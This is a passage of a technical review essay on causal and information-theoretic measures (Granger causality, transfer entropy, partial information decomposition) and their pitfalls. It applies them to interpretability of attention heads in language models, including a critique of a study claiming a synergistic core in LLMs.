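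In the earlier example $y_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + e_t$, with both noise variances equal to 1, $F^{\text{op}}$ is 0.25 and the Granger value is 0.223. If the analyst also conditions on a component that predicts $x$ with an $R^2$ of 0.76, the Granger value falls to 0.058, and with an $R^2$ of 0.99 it falls to 0.0025. In all three cases, raising $x$ by one unit still raises the next $y$ by half a unit. Conditioning on more variables can't raise the Granger value, because extra variables never lower $R^2$.

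Cattafesta and colleagues compared the Granger measure with the response measure in brain scans of ten people at rest, covering 80 regions in eight networks. The Granger measure was 39.4% lower than the response measure when they conditioned only on the target network, and 73.0% lower when they also conditioned on all the other regions. They calculated the response measure from coefficients fitted to the same recordings rather than by stimulating the brain, so hidden sources could have distorted it too.

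Attention heads also overlap a great deal. Each head gets its attention weights by matching vectors called queries and keys, and the vectors it then averages are called values. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* reports how well linear regression predicts one head's keys from those of others in Llama-3.1 8B on ordinary web text:

| Heads used as predictors | $R^2$ for keys | Share of $F^{\text{op}}$ that would remain |
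|---|---|---|
| One | 0.57 (median over pairs) | 43% |
| Best three | 0.71 (mean) | 29% |
| Best five | 0.76 (mean) | 24% |

The last column applies the formula of Cattafesta and colleagues, treating each head's contribution as a single number that is as predictable as the head's keys. The true figure for a head's output could be higher or lower, because the study measured keys, queries and values but not outputs. Values determine what a head passes on, and the weights that produce them overlap much less between heads than the weights that produce keys. But an analyst who conditions on hundreds of heads will predict the source better than one who conditions on five.

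The same study shows that shared sources are common. In trained OLMo-2 7B, a head's best predictor is usually in the same layer, where heads cannot influence each other. For two scalar Gaussian variables, an $R^2$ of 0.57 corresponds to 0.61 bits of mutual information, so a pairwise analysis could find strong links between heads that only read the same residual stream. Training creates most of this overlap. In an untrained Llama-3.1 8B, the average $R^2$ between two heads' keys was below 0.05, so a method that works on a randomly initialised network may still fail on a trained one.

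In another experiment, the researchers replaced half of the key vectors in Llama-3.1 8B with reconstructions from other heads. The model's average accuracy on a set of maths tests fell only from 36.8% to 34.8%. The original keys may still have mattered, since the model used the reconstructed ones in their place. Likewise, a low conditional value means only that the head is replaceable.

Under Granger's definition, a source with no information of its own has no independent influence, so a value near zero is correct. But that value doesn't tell an analyst what would happen if they changed the head. Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a finding that the mechanisms that keep neural circuits working after damage also make Granger analysis fail. Ablation has a related weakness, because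 other heads may compensate for the missing one.

In principle, an analyst can undo the shrinkage by dividing the measure by $1-R^2$. But if $R^2$ is 0.99, this multiplies any error in the estimate by 100, and if the duplicate is exact, the measure and $1-R^2$ are both zero, so the correction is undefined.

### Noise, coarse sampling and filtering

Economists and neuroscientists usually work with imperfect recordings. Elvira measured the effect of noise in a simulated chain of five components. Each component kept 0.2 of its own previous value and received 0.6 of its neighbour's, and each recording had 500 time steps. These are the averages over 500 simulations:

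| Noise level | Fitted coefficient of a true link | True links found | Reported links that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 0.31–0.38 | 100% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 0.19–0.27 | 82% | 96% |
| 2.0 | 0.13–0.19 | 38% | 94% |

Noise in the source's record pulls the fitted coefficients towards zero, so the test misses real links. A method that models the noise found every true link at every noise level, but at the highest level only 31% of the links it reported were true. Elvira attributes the false links to a threshold that needs improving.

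The same kind of noise still creates false links when there is more data. Elvira simulated a similar five-component chain with 200,000 time steps and fitted an ordinary regression to three past values of each component. The regression gave 50 nonzero coefficients, but the true system has nine, counting each component's effect on itself. The extra coefficients have the same cause as the false link in the earlier example of noisy records, and a longer recording only makes them easier to detect.

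Coarse sampling can make an indirect influence look stronger than a direct one. If an analyst records Elvira's five-component chain only every second step, the coefficient from a component's immediate neighbour becomes $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. The coefficient from the component two places away, which has no direct effect, becomes $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Recording only every second layer of a transformer can cause a similar error, because influence that passes through a skipped layer looks direct.

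Filtering blends each value with earlier ones. Functional MRI filters neural activity in this way because it measures a slow change in blood oxygen that follows the activity. A regression may need a much longer history to describe filtered data, and if the history is too short, the fit can miss real links and add false ones. In a language model, averaging a component's activations over several tokens is also a filter.

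### Estimation or interpretation?

In a 2017 critique, Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon argued that Granger causality estimates in neuroscience can be severely biased or highly variable, and that the method doesn't reveal the mechanisms behind an observed effect. Their main opponents were Barnett, Barrett and Seth, three of the method's leading developers, whose longest reply was *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience* (2018).

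The dispute about bias and variance concerned the estimation procedure. Analysts often fit two separate regressions, one with the source's past and one without it. Even if the full set of series depends on only three past values, the series left after dropping one generally depend on infinitely many, because their distant past carries information about the missing series. A short history in the smaller regression therefore biases the result, while a long one adds coefficients and makes the estimate more variable. *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* (Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2017) gives the same explanation.

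The remedy is to fit only the full regression and calculate the smaller one from it. Barnett and colleagues tested this on Stokes and Purdon's example of three series, using 10,000 simulated recordings of 500 time steps each, and the exaggerated bias and variance disappeared. They noted that other researchers had recognised the problem by 2006 and that it already had several solutions. Stokes and Purdon conceded that a single fit solves the problem and regretted missing some of the earlier papers (*In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, 2017). They added that many analysts still fit two regressions, probably without knowing the risk.

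The dispute about mechanisms concerned interpretation. Stokes and Purdon had shown that Granger causality ignores the target's own dynamics. To see what this means, let

$$y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

where $x$ and $e$ are again fresh noise with a variance of 1. The Granger value from $x$ to $y$ is 0.223 for any stable value of $a$, because the target's own past accounts for the term $a\,y_{t-1}$ in both predictions. But if someone raises $x$ by one unit for a single step, the total change in $y$ over all later steps is 0.5 when $a=0$ and 5 when $a=0.9$.

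Barnett and colleagues agreed that the measure has this property, which they had already described in 2010, but denied that it was a fault. They argued that Granger causality measures "directed information flow", a statistical dependence between recorded signals, and that researchers who want the mechanism should use a method such as dynamic causal modelling, which compares explicit models of the circuit. Stokes and Purdon replied that researchers would interpret "information flow" as a mechanism anyway. Faes and colleagues thought that the critique relied on an outdated form of the measure, but agreed that the measure is hard to interpret, partly because of the unfortunate name "causality".

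Barnett and colleagues were right that better software removes the estimation fault. The two sides also disagree about interpretation, though not about the mathematics, and which side is right depends on what the analyst wants to know. People who study trained networks usually want to know how a component affects the output, and for them Stokes and Purdon's objection holds.

Mehler and Kording argue that words such as "connectivity", "causality" and "flow" lead researchers to treat correlations as mechanisms, and they use a sentence from one of Kording's own earlier papers as an example. They suggest plainer terms, such as "improvement in predictive power". The same caution applies to a diagram of "information flow" between attention heads if the arrows come only from recordings.

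### What a complete recording solves

Mehler and Kording mainly object that neuroscientists record a few hundred neurons at most, while the unrecorded ones probably have far more influence. They accept that an analyst could estimate the influences between neurons if all the neurons were recorded, they were noisy, and their rule for responding to inputs were known. A trained network meets all of these conditions except noise.

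Many of the problems above are therefore avoidable. An analyst can record every activation at every layer and token position, including those of any shared source inside the network, with no measurement error beyond rounding. Coarse sampling and filtering happen only if the analyst skips layers or averages activations.

Analysts often create hidden sources by summarising vectors as single numbers. Suppose the shared signal $Z$ is one of 64 independent numbers in a vector, all with a variance of 1, and the analyst conditions on their sum. The two heads from the first example still share 0.73 of their original 0.74 bits, even though every recording is exact. Conditioning on the whole vector would remove the false link. Granger causality can do this, and *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) extends it to groups of variables, but the regression becomes much larger.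 Each head in GPT-2 small averages vectors of 64 numbers, so a test between two heads with one past value involves $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ coefficients, before the analyst conditions on anything else.

Analysing only some components has the same effect. A study of every attention head in GPT-2 small still leaves out the neurons, which also write to the residual stream. Any neuron whose output several later heads read is then a hidden shared source.

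Near-duplicate components remain a problem even if the analyst records everything, and the lack of noise makes it worse. In a noisy system, each component varies partly on its own, which helps separate its effect from the others'. In a network without added noise, conditioning on the complete residual stream before layer 5 removes the false link between heads $X$ and $Y$, but the measured influence would also be zero if $X$ really did drive $Y$, because that stream determines both heads. To remove the confounding and keep any real influence, the analyst would have to condition on $Z$ but not the rest of the stream, which requires knowing in advance which signals both heads read.

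## Why do pairwise measures miss or misplace joint effects?

Duplicate components carry the same information, so conditioning on one hides the other's contribution. Other information is available only from several components together. The standard example is the exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they match. James and colleagues built two small systems from it to show where transfer entropy goes wrong.

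In one system, $X$ and $Y$ are fair coins tossed anew at every step, and $Z$ compares their last values:

$$Z_t = X_{t-1} \oplus Y_{t-1}$$

Neither coin alone gives any information about $Z$, so the transfer entropy to $Z$ is zero from $X$ and from $Y$. Yet the two tosses together determine $Z$, and reversing the result of either toss always changes it. A map of pairwise transfer entropies would show three unconnected components.

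In the other system, the target's own past takes the place of the second coin:

$$Y_t = X_{t-1} \oplus Y_{t-1}$$

The past of $Y$ alone gives no information about $Y_t$, and adding the past of $X$ removes all the uncertainty, so the transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is 1 bit. But the past of $X$ alone gives no information about $Y_t$ either, so an analyst who started with the past of $X$ and then added the past of $Y$ would credit the whole bit to $Y$'s own history.

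James and colleagues reserve the term "information flow" for information that comes solely from the source's past. By that definition, nothing flows from $X$ to $Y$ here, and transfer entropy overstates the flow by a full bit. Transfer entropy does correctly indicate that $X$ influences $Y$, since flipping $X$ always flips the next $Y$, but it is a mistake to attribute the bit to $X$ alone.

### What conditioning removes and adds

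Both results follow from a property of conditional mutual information, which partial information decomposition makes explicit. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed this method for dividing what two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, tell about a target $Y$ into four parts:

- redundancy $R$, which either source gives alone
- unique information $U_1$, which only $X_1$ gives
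- unique information $U_2$, which only $X_2$ gives
- synergy $S$, which only the two together give

Three quantities from Shannon's theory constrain these parts:

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$

$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives

$$I(X_1;Y \mid X_2) = U_1 + S$$

Conditioning on $X_2$ removes the redundancy, as intended, but it also adds the synergy. Transfer entropy is the case in which $X_2$ is the target's own past, so it equals the source's unique information plus the synergy between the source's past and the target's past. Lagged mutual information equals the source's unique information plus the redundancy. In the second exclusive-or system, the whole bit is synergy.

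Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, explain the two parts of transfer entropy in terms of control. If $Y$ copies $X$, anyone who controls $X$ can set $Y$ to 1 without knowing $Y$'s current value. In the exclusive-or system, $X=0$ leaves $Y$ unchanged and $X=1$ flips it, so the controller must first find out that value. They call unique information state-independent transfer and synergy state-dependent transfer.

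They also reanalysed the sleep apnoea recording that Schreiber had used to compare transfer entropy with lagged mutual information. The state-independent part of the transfer entropy was consistent with zero in both directions. They interpret this to mean that lagged mutual information had detected only what heart rate and breathing shared, while transfer entropy had detected only an influence that depended on the state of the target. A plot that does not rely on the decomposition partly supports this interpretation. Heart rate was most informative about the next breathing value when chest volume was low, somewhat less informative when it was high, and barely informative in between.

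### Three equations, four unknowns

The three equations do not determine the four parts. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the inputs are two fair coins, the output has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Each input alone gives 0.31 bits about the output, and both together give all 0.81. The equations fix $S-R$ at 0.19 bits but allow any redundancy from 0 to 0.31 bits. If independent coins cannot share information about anything, then $R=0$, each input has 0.31 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.19 bits. If the inputs are interchangeable because each gives the same information about each outcome, then $R=0.31$, neither input has any unique information, and the synergy is 0.50 bits.

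Williams and Beer chose a definition that gives the second answer. For each outcome of the target, they take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about it, then average over outcomes. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) recounts an objection that soon followed. Suppose the sources are two independent coin flips and the target is a record of both. Knowing either flip rules out two of the four possible outcomes, so each flip provides 1 bit about every outcome, and the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though the two flips provide information about different halves of the record.

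An obvious fix is to impose the identity property, which requires the redundancy about such a record to equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero here. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that a decomposition with this property cannot both extend to more than two sources and always avoid negative parts. Other fixes have had similar trouble. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best.

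The conflict also arises without the identity property. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved that three ordinary properties of information cannot all carry over to the decomposition: the parts are never negative, relabelling a variable's values changes nothing, and redundancy follows a chain rule. Under this rule, the redundancy about a pair of targets equals the redundancy about the first plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known.

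For example, let the sources be two coins, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and let the target be the pair $(X_1, X_1 \oplus X_2)$.

- Starting with $X_1$, the sources share nothing about it, because the second coin is independent of it. Once $X_1$ is known, the first coin has nothing to add about the exclusive-or. The total is 0 bits.
- Starting with the exclusive-or, neither coin alone says anything about it. Once it is known, either coin reveals $X_1$ completely. The total is 1 bit.

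The order in which someone lists the two halves of the target should not matter, so one of the properties has to go.

These choices change conclusions about transfer entropy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) gives an example in which the whole transfer entropy is state-independent under one definition of redundancy and state-dependent under Williams and Beer's. Williams and Beer's finding of no state-independent transfer in the apnoea data may also depend on their definition, because a definition that overstates redundancy understates unique information.

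James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, avoid the decomposition by borrowing a quantity from cryptography: the information shared by the source's past and the target's present that an eavesdropper who sees the target's past could not work out. Their practical measure is an upper bound on that quantity. It is the lowest conditional mutual information between the source's past and the target's present that can be obtained by blurring the target's past in any way before conditioning on it. Blurring it completely gives the lagged mutual information, and not blurring it at all gives the transfer entropy, so the measure cannot exceed either. In the second exclusive-or system the measure is zero, and the whole bit counts as synergistic.

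They applied the measure to whether the S&P 500 index and 252 of its stocks rose or fell each day from 2000 to 2008. The index significantly drove 80 stocks in this sense, and no stock significantly drove the index. However, for a fixed amount of data, the measure gives more false positives than transfer entropy. They therefore recommend transfer entropy for deciding whether a link exists, and their own measure for estimating its size.

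### Joint effects in evolved circuits

The exclusive-or is an extreme case, and the practical importance of these failures depends on how often systems use anything like it. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami examined this in their evolved artificial brains, which are built from logic gates with two inputs. They first calculated what transfer entropy reports for all 16 possible gates when the inputs are independent fair coins:

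| Gates | Output entropy (bits) | Transfer entropy from the two inputs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or and its negation (2) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| AND, OR and variants (8) | 0.81 | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Copy or negation of one input (4) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Constant output (2) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The shortfall is the output entropy minus the sum of the two transfer entropies. In the decomposition, it equals synergy minus redundancy, so it does not measure joint effects alone. For instance, if both inputs of an AND gate received the same coin flip, the sum would exceed the output entropy by 1 bit.

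The table's method also misplaces credit, though less severely, for an AND gate whose second input is the target's own past. It assigns 0.5 bits to the outside source and 0.31 bits to the target's past, although swapping the two inputs would not change the gate's output.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami then removed each gate in turn from every brain that detected motion or located sounds perfectly, and counted a gate as essential if its removal harmed performance. The motion brains had 5.2 essential gates on average and the sound brains 7.1. Applying the table to these gates gave an average shortfall of 1.33 bits per motion brain, against 3.31 bits correctly attributed. For the sound brains the figures were 2.39 and 3.95 bits. If none of the essential gates had a constant output, these averages imply that the exclusive-or and its negation made up about a seventh of the essential gates in motion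 brains and a little over a fifth in sound brains. Selection for a simple task evidently produces such gates quite often when they are available as building blocks. A transformer has no ready-made exclusive-or gates, so these shares don't apply to it.

Joint effects do not fully explain the links that transfer entropy missed in the recorded activity of these brains. Transfer entropy missed a larger share of links in motion brains than in sound brains, even though the sound brains used more exclusive-or gates. AND and OR gates give a positive transfer entropy from both inputs, so a test that counts any positive value should find their links. Transfer entropy misses both links into an exclusive-or gate entirely only when the gate's inputs are balanced, which is not guaranteed inside a working circuit.

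*Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka, 2025) shows how quickly an exclusive-or becomes detectable from each input alone as the inputs become unbalanced. If one coin lands on 1 in 70% of cases and the other in 80%, they share 0.24 and 0.08 bits with the output, respectively. Even if both land on 1 in only 55% of cases, each shares 0.007 bits with the output. Chance would produce about a tenth of that on average from 1,000 samples, so a significance test would probably find the link. Ranking pairs by mutual information would still place these pairs near the bottom, although the two coins together determine the output completely.

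### Conditioning on more components

Defenders of transfer entropy can reply that the first exclusive-or system is a problem only for pairwise analysis. Conditioning on $Y$ raises the transfer entropy from $X$ to $Z$ from zero to 1 bit, and conditioning on $X$ does the same for the transfer entropy from $Y$ to $Z$, so conditional transfer entropy recovers both links.

However, the analyst must condition on the right component. Sun and colleagues' algorithm starts with the source that is most informative alone, so it finds nothing and stops when the target is a balanced exclusive-or of its sources. Kořenek and colleagues note that the problem extends to any number of sources. If the target records whether an odd number of $k$ coins landed on 1, any $k-1$ of the coins together reveal nothing about it. For one attention head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, the analyst would have 8,646 pairs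 of heads in earlier layers to test, and 374,660 triples.

Conditioning on everything at once avoids the search but needs far more data. Each additional two-state component doubles the number of combinations in which the analyst must estimate probabilities. When the analyst conditions on five such components with 1,000 samples, the estimated information between an unrelated two-state source and target averages 0.02 bits by chance alone. With 20 components, there are about a million combinations, and most never occur in the recording.

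Conditional transfer entropy can be ambiguous even with unlimited data. In the first exclusive-or system, it is 1 bit from each source, which adds up to 2 bits for a target that has only 1. It also gives the same two arrows for an exclusive-or as for a sum of two independent inputs, where each input is informative alone. James and colleagues argue that no diagram made of arrows between pairs can represent this difference, and suggest diagrams in which one link can join several components.

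Kořenek and colleagues turn this suggestion into a definition. A set of sources $X_I$ has a causal effect on $Y$ only if it remains informative whichever other sources $K$ the analyst conditions on, including none:

$$\mathrm{OCTE}_{X_I \to Y} = \min_{K}\, I(X_I;Y \mid K)$$

In an exclusive-or with balanced inputs, each source scores zero because it gives no information about the output when $K$ is empty. The pair scores 1 bit, so the diagram has one link from the pair to the output. In a sum of independent inputs, each source scores above zero and has its own link.

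The definition was tested on a detailed simulation of a human cortical neuron, in which a branch of the cell responds strongly to either of two inputs alone but weakly to both together. Across 400 quarter-second windows, neither input alone shared significant information with the branch's activity, compared with surrogate data made by shuffling the inputs, but the two together shared 0.46 bits. When the analysis included the branch, it also correctly showed that the inputs reached the cell body only through that branch.

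The definition becomes harder to apply as sources are added, because the number of possible conditioning sets doubles with each one. Any set that contains a cause also counts as a cause, so the analyst needs a further step to find the sets that matter. The definition also cannot distinguish an exclusive-or from exact duplication. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are copies of one fair coin flip and $Y$ equals both. Each copy scores zero because the other can replace it, and the pair scores 1 bit. The exclusive-or gives the same scores. Unconditional mutual information with $Y$ does distinguish the two cases, since it is 1 bit for each copy and zero for each exclusive-or input.

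For trained networks, the more serious difficulty is that a balanced exclusive-or input does not count as a cause. Kořenek and colleagues point out that interventions have a similar ambiguity. Setting $X_1$ to 1 while $X_2$ remains random leaves $Y$ equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the overall distribution shows no effect, but if $X_2$ is held fixed, changing $X_1$ always changes $Y$. Someone who wants to know what a component does on a particular prompt needs to measure the effect with $X_2$ fixed, because everything else on that prompt has a definite value.

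### Gating in transformers

Transformers multiply activations by one another, although they have no logic gates. In an attention head, the attention weights multiply the values, and both depend on the text. In Llama-type models, each MLP neuron also multiplies two functions of its input. In both cases, one factor can control how much of the other gets through.

Mutual information easily detects a simple on-off gate. Let $A$ be 0 or 1 and $V$ be −1 or 1, each with equal probability, and let the output be $A \times V$. The gate $A$ shares 1 bit with the output because it determines whether the output is zero. But its correlation with the output is zero, so a linear Granger test would miss its effect.

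Selection between positions is more troublesome. Suppose that a head attends fully to one of two positions, that $A$ determines which, and that the values $V_1$ and $V_2$ at those positions are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. The output is the value $A$ selects. Each value shares 0.19 bits with the output, but $A$ shares none, because the output is equally likely to be −1 or 1 whichever position $A$ selects. Yet redirecting the head's attention would change the output whenever the two values differ, which is half the time. An earlier component that affected only where this head attends would have no mutual information with the head's output, so an analyst could wrongly leave that component out of the circuit.

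As with the exclusive-or, the information from $A$ alone is exactly zero because the values are balanced. If one position usually holds 1 and the other −1, $A$ becomes informative by itself. The analyst can record the attention weights and condition on them, which raises the information between $V_1$ and the output from 0.19 to 0.5 bits. Real attention weights are continuous and can spread over thousands of positions, so conditioning on them requires either coarse categories, such as the most attended position, or a model of how the weights and values combine.

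Searching for gates by looking for high synergy is unreliable, because addition also produces synergy. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, showed this for Gaussian variables. If the target is the sum of two independent inputs and a noise term, all with variance 1, each input alone gives 0.29 bits about the target, but the two together give 0.79 bits, which is 0.21 bits more than the sum. The excess comes from the logarithm in the formula for mutual information. Knowing one input removes one of the target's three units of variance, and knowing both removes two.

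Barrett also proved that, for a single Gaussian target, a broad class of definitions all set redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target. In the example above, this gives 0.29 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information for either input, even though the inputs are independent and simply add. Attention heads also add their outputs to the residual stream, so two heads can have high synergy without either one gating the other.

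## Do synergistic attention heads matter more to a language model?

If adding two heads' outputs is enough to create synergy, a head with high synergy need not do anything special. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues argue that in practice such heads do. They apply an information measure from neuroscience to language models, following a 2022 brain-imaging study by team member Andrea Luppi and others. That study found high synergy in brain regions associated with complex thought and high redundancy in regions that handle the senses and movement.

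### From generated text to a ranking of heads

The team wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories ranging from correcting grammar to writing dialogue. The model answered each prompt with 100 tokens. At every token, the team recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector. This produced a time series of 100 values for each head on each prompt, with one time step per generated token.

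They then apply integrated information decomposition to every pair of heads. This method, which Pedro Mediano and others introduced in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021), extends partial information decomposition to systems that change over time. It divides up the mutual information between a pair's state at one step and its state at the next:

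$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1})$$

At the first step, this information can be redundant, unique to one head, unique to the other, or synergistic. At the next step it can take any of the same four forms, which gives 16 parts. For example, if one head copies the other, information that was unique to one becomes redundant.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use two of the 16 parts: persistent redundancy, which is information that each head carries on its own at both steps, and persistent synergy, which is information that only the two heads together carry at both steps. For each head, they average both quantities over prompts and over all pairs that include it, then rank the heads by each average. A head's score is its synergy rank minus its redundancy rank, so heads whose interactions are mostly synergistic score high.

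### A synergistic middle

In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, heads in the middle layers had high scores, while those in the early and late layers had low scores. The team found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they analysed experts instead of heads. Experts are alternative blocks of neurons within a layer, and each token passes through only a few of them. The team calls the middle layers a synergistic core, by analogy with the brain.

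The pattern seems to come from training. In published training snapshots of the model Pythia-1B, it was absent at the earliest steps and emerged gradually. When the team treated the pairwise values as networks, the synergy network had short routes between any two heads and the redundancy network had more distinct clusters, as Luppi and others had found in the brain.

These findings are all observational, so the team also intervened on the models. They let the intact model write an answer, gave the same tokens to a copy with some heads (or experts) ablated, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. In all four models they tested, the probabilities changed more when they removed the most synergistic heads or experts first than when they removed heads or experts in random order.

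Adding random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads lowered the models' accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, much more than adding it to randomly chosen heads. Adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered accuracy least.

In the last experiment, they trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, choosing either the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the choice made no significant difference. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems itself and training favours its better attempts, training the most synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. The team suggests that supervised fine-tuning mostly makes a model memorise, which any part of the network can do, while reinforcement learning helps it generalise.

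The team reports the advantage as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among runs of the same kind, corrected for small samples. $g$ was about 1.4 over random heads and about 5.0 over redundant ones. These values are large, but they don't show how many percentage points of accuracy the model gained, because even a small gain can produce a large $g$ when repeated runs give similar results.

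The advantage over random heads is also uncertain because each method had only five runs. A $g$ of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 2.7. The team also evaluated each run on MATH at six points and reported the best result, which favours the method whose scores fluctuate most. The advantage over redundant heads is too large for these problems to explain.

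### Synergy or position?

The interventions show that heads with high synergy scores matter more in these models, but not that synergy is the reason, because the score is closely tied to the layer. The random heads came from all layers, while the synergistic ones were mostly in the middle. Middle layers might matter more for some unrelated reason, and then any score that peaked there would pick out important heads.

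A layer-matched control would address this. The analyst could ablate the most and least synergistic heads within each layer, or compare the synergistic heads with an equal number of random heads from each layer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report neither comparison. The fine-tuning experiment also lacks a layer-matched control, so training the redundant half mostly means training heads in the early and late layers.

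Removing many heads from a few neighbouring layers might also do more damage than removing the same number from across the whole model, because fewer heads remain nearby to compensate. This can't be the whole explanation, since the redundant heads were also concentrated in certain layers and disturbing them did the least harm.

A layer's position could make it more or less important. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite some studies in which removing middle layers did little harm to models, and others in which those layers held the richest representations. They suggest that the first set of studies used tasks that need little integration of information. That would explain the disagreement, but a layer-matched control is still needed to show that synergy identifies the important heads within a layer.

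### Unrelated heads can score as synergistic

The score also depends on the definition of redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's definition, which compares the two sources outcome by outcome. However, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) states that the same study used minimum mutual information, which takes the smaller of the two sources' totals. Rosas is an author of both papers.

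The discrepancy may be only in the labelling. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the study in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, using public software for the method. They used minimum mutual information but wrote it with the symbol that usually stands for Williams and Beer's definition.

Either definition can report synergy between heads that have nothing to do with each other. Write $I_{a\to b}$ for the mutual information between $a$ at one step and $b$ at the next, where $a$ and $b$ can each be head 1, head 2 or both (12). With minimum mutual information, persistent redundancy is the smallest of the four values between single heads:

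$$R = \min_{i,j} I_{i\to j}$$

Working through the 16 parts gives the persistent synergy:

$$S = I_{12\to12} - \max_j I_{12\to j} - \max_i I_{i\to12} + \sum_i \max_j I_{i\to j} - \max_j \min_i I_{i\to j}$$

Consider three pairs of coin series:

| Pair of series | Persistent synergy (bits) | Persistent redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one coin that repeats its last value 90% of the time | 0 | 0.53 |
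| Two coins that are random individually, but whether they match stays the same 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 |
| Two unrelated coins that each repeat their last value 90% of the time | 1.06 | 0 |

The first two rows match what the names suggest. In the third row, each coin shares 0.53 bits with its own next value and nothing with the other coin, so the formula gives $1.06 - 0.53 - 0.53 + 1.06 - 0 = 1.06$ bits. The measure therefore assigns two unrelated coins twice as much synergy as a pair with a real joint pattern. Williams and Beer's definition gives the same values in all three rows.

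This happens because their definition, as described earlier, gives nonzero redundancy for a record of two independent coin flips. The pair's next state is such a record, and because the parts have to add up to the total, the false redundancy produces false synergy. Barrett's result for Gaussian variables doesn't justify using minimum mutual information here, because it covers a single target and this target is a pair. A definition that gives zero redundancy for unrelated sources would also give zero persistent synergy in the third row.

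More generally, each head's current value shares some information with its next value. For two unrelated heads, the persistent synergy is twice the smaller of these two amounts. A head therefore scores high if its output length changes slowly and independently of the others, and low if its length rises and falls with many others. Ablating a low-scoring head might do little damage because other heads duplicate it, so the ablation results could be correct even if the high-scoring heads don't integrate information.

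The same explanation could account for the networks' shapes. Heads that vary together form clusters, whereas a slowly changing head would have high synergy with every other slowly changing head, which creates short routes and no clusters. The explanation would also fit the Pythia result if training gives the middle heads their slow, independent variation. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the published ranking it accounts for, although it would be easy to compare that ranking with one based on each head's own persistence.

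### What a length series leaves out

Measuring only the length of a head's output vector discards its direction, which carries most of the information the head passes on. If a head writes one vector for "Paris" and another of the same length for "Rome", its series of lengths is constant and contains no information about the city. The length does depend on how the head distributes its attention, because averaging dissimilar vectors usually gives a shorter one.

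The team also measures the vector's length before the head's output weights transform it, so a long vector can still change the residual stream only slightly. They acknowledge that using length is a simplification and that they left the feed-forward blocks out of the analysis.

A series of 100 tokens is short for this purpose, especially if the lengths change slowly. If two unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.9 between successive values, 100 steps provide about as much information about their relationship as 10 independent observations, and a chance correlation of 0.3 between the series is typical. Any gradual drift over the response, for instance because the heads have increasingly many tokens to attend to, would also make unrelated heads appear related.

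Averaging over 60 prompts and many pairs makes the ranking more stable, but it doesn't remove the upward bias of estimates from short samples. This bias is larger for slowly changing series, so it differs between heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no comparison with surrogate data, which would show how large the bias is.

### A partial replication and a false contradiction

Zhang, Shen and colleagues studied five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on ten grade-school maths questions, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. They use the more neutral terms "composition" for persistent synergy and "preservation" for persistent redundancy, and do not claim that language models and brains are equivalent. The highest-scoring heads were again away from the first and last layers, although in the smallest model they were somewhat before the middle. When the team analysed only the neuron blocks, synergy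 instead increased gradually towards the later middle layers.

They also ablated heads in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy fell most when they started with the most synergistic heads, less when they chose heads at random, and least when they started with the most redundant ones. They excluded the first and last layers, so those two layers cannot explain the difference. A head's position among the remaining layers still could, because they did not match heads by layer either. When they removed whole layers, removing middle ones tended to disturb later layers most, as one would expect if position mattered by itself.

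This result from a separate group helps confirm that the ranking predicts damage. It is weaker evidence that the ranking measures synergy, because the group also relied on output lengths and minimum mutual information and would have reproduced any artefact of those choices.

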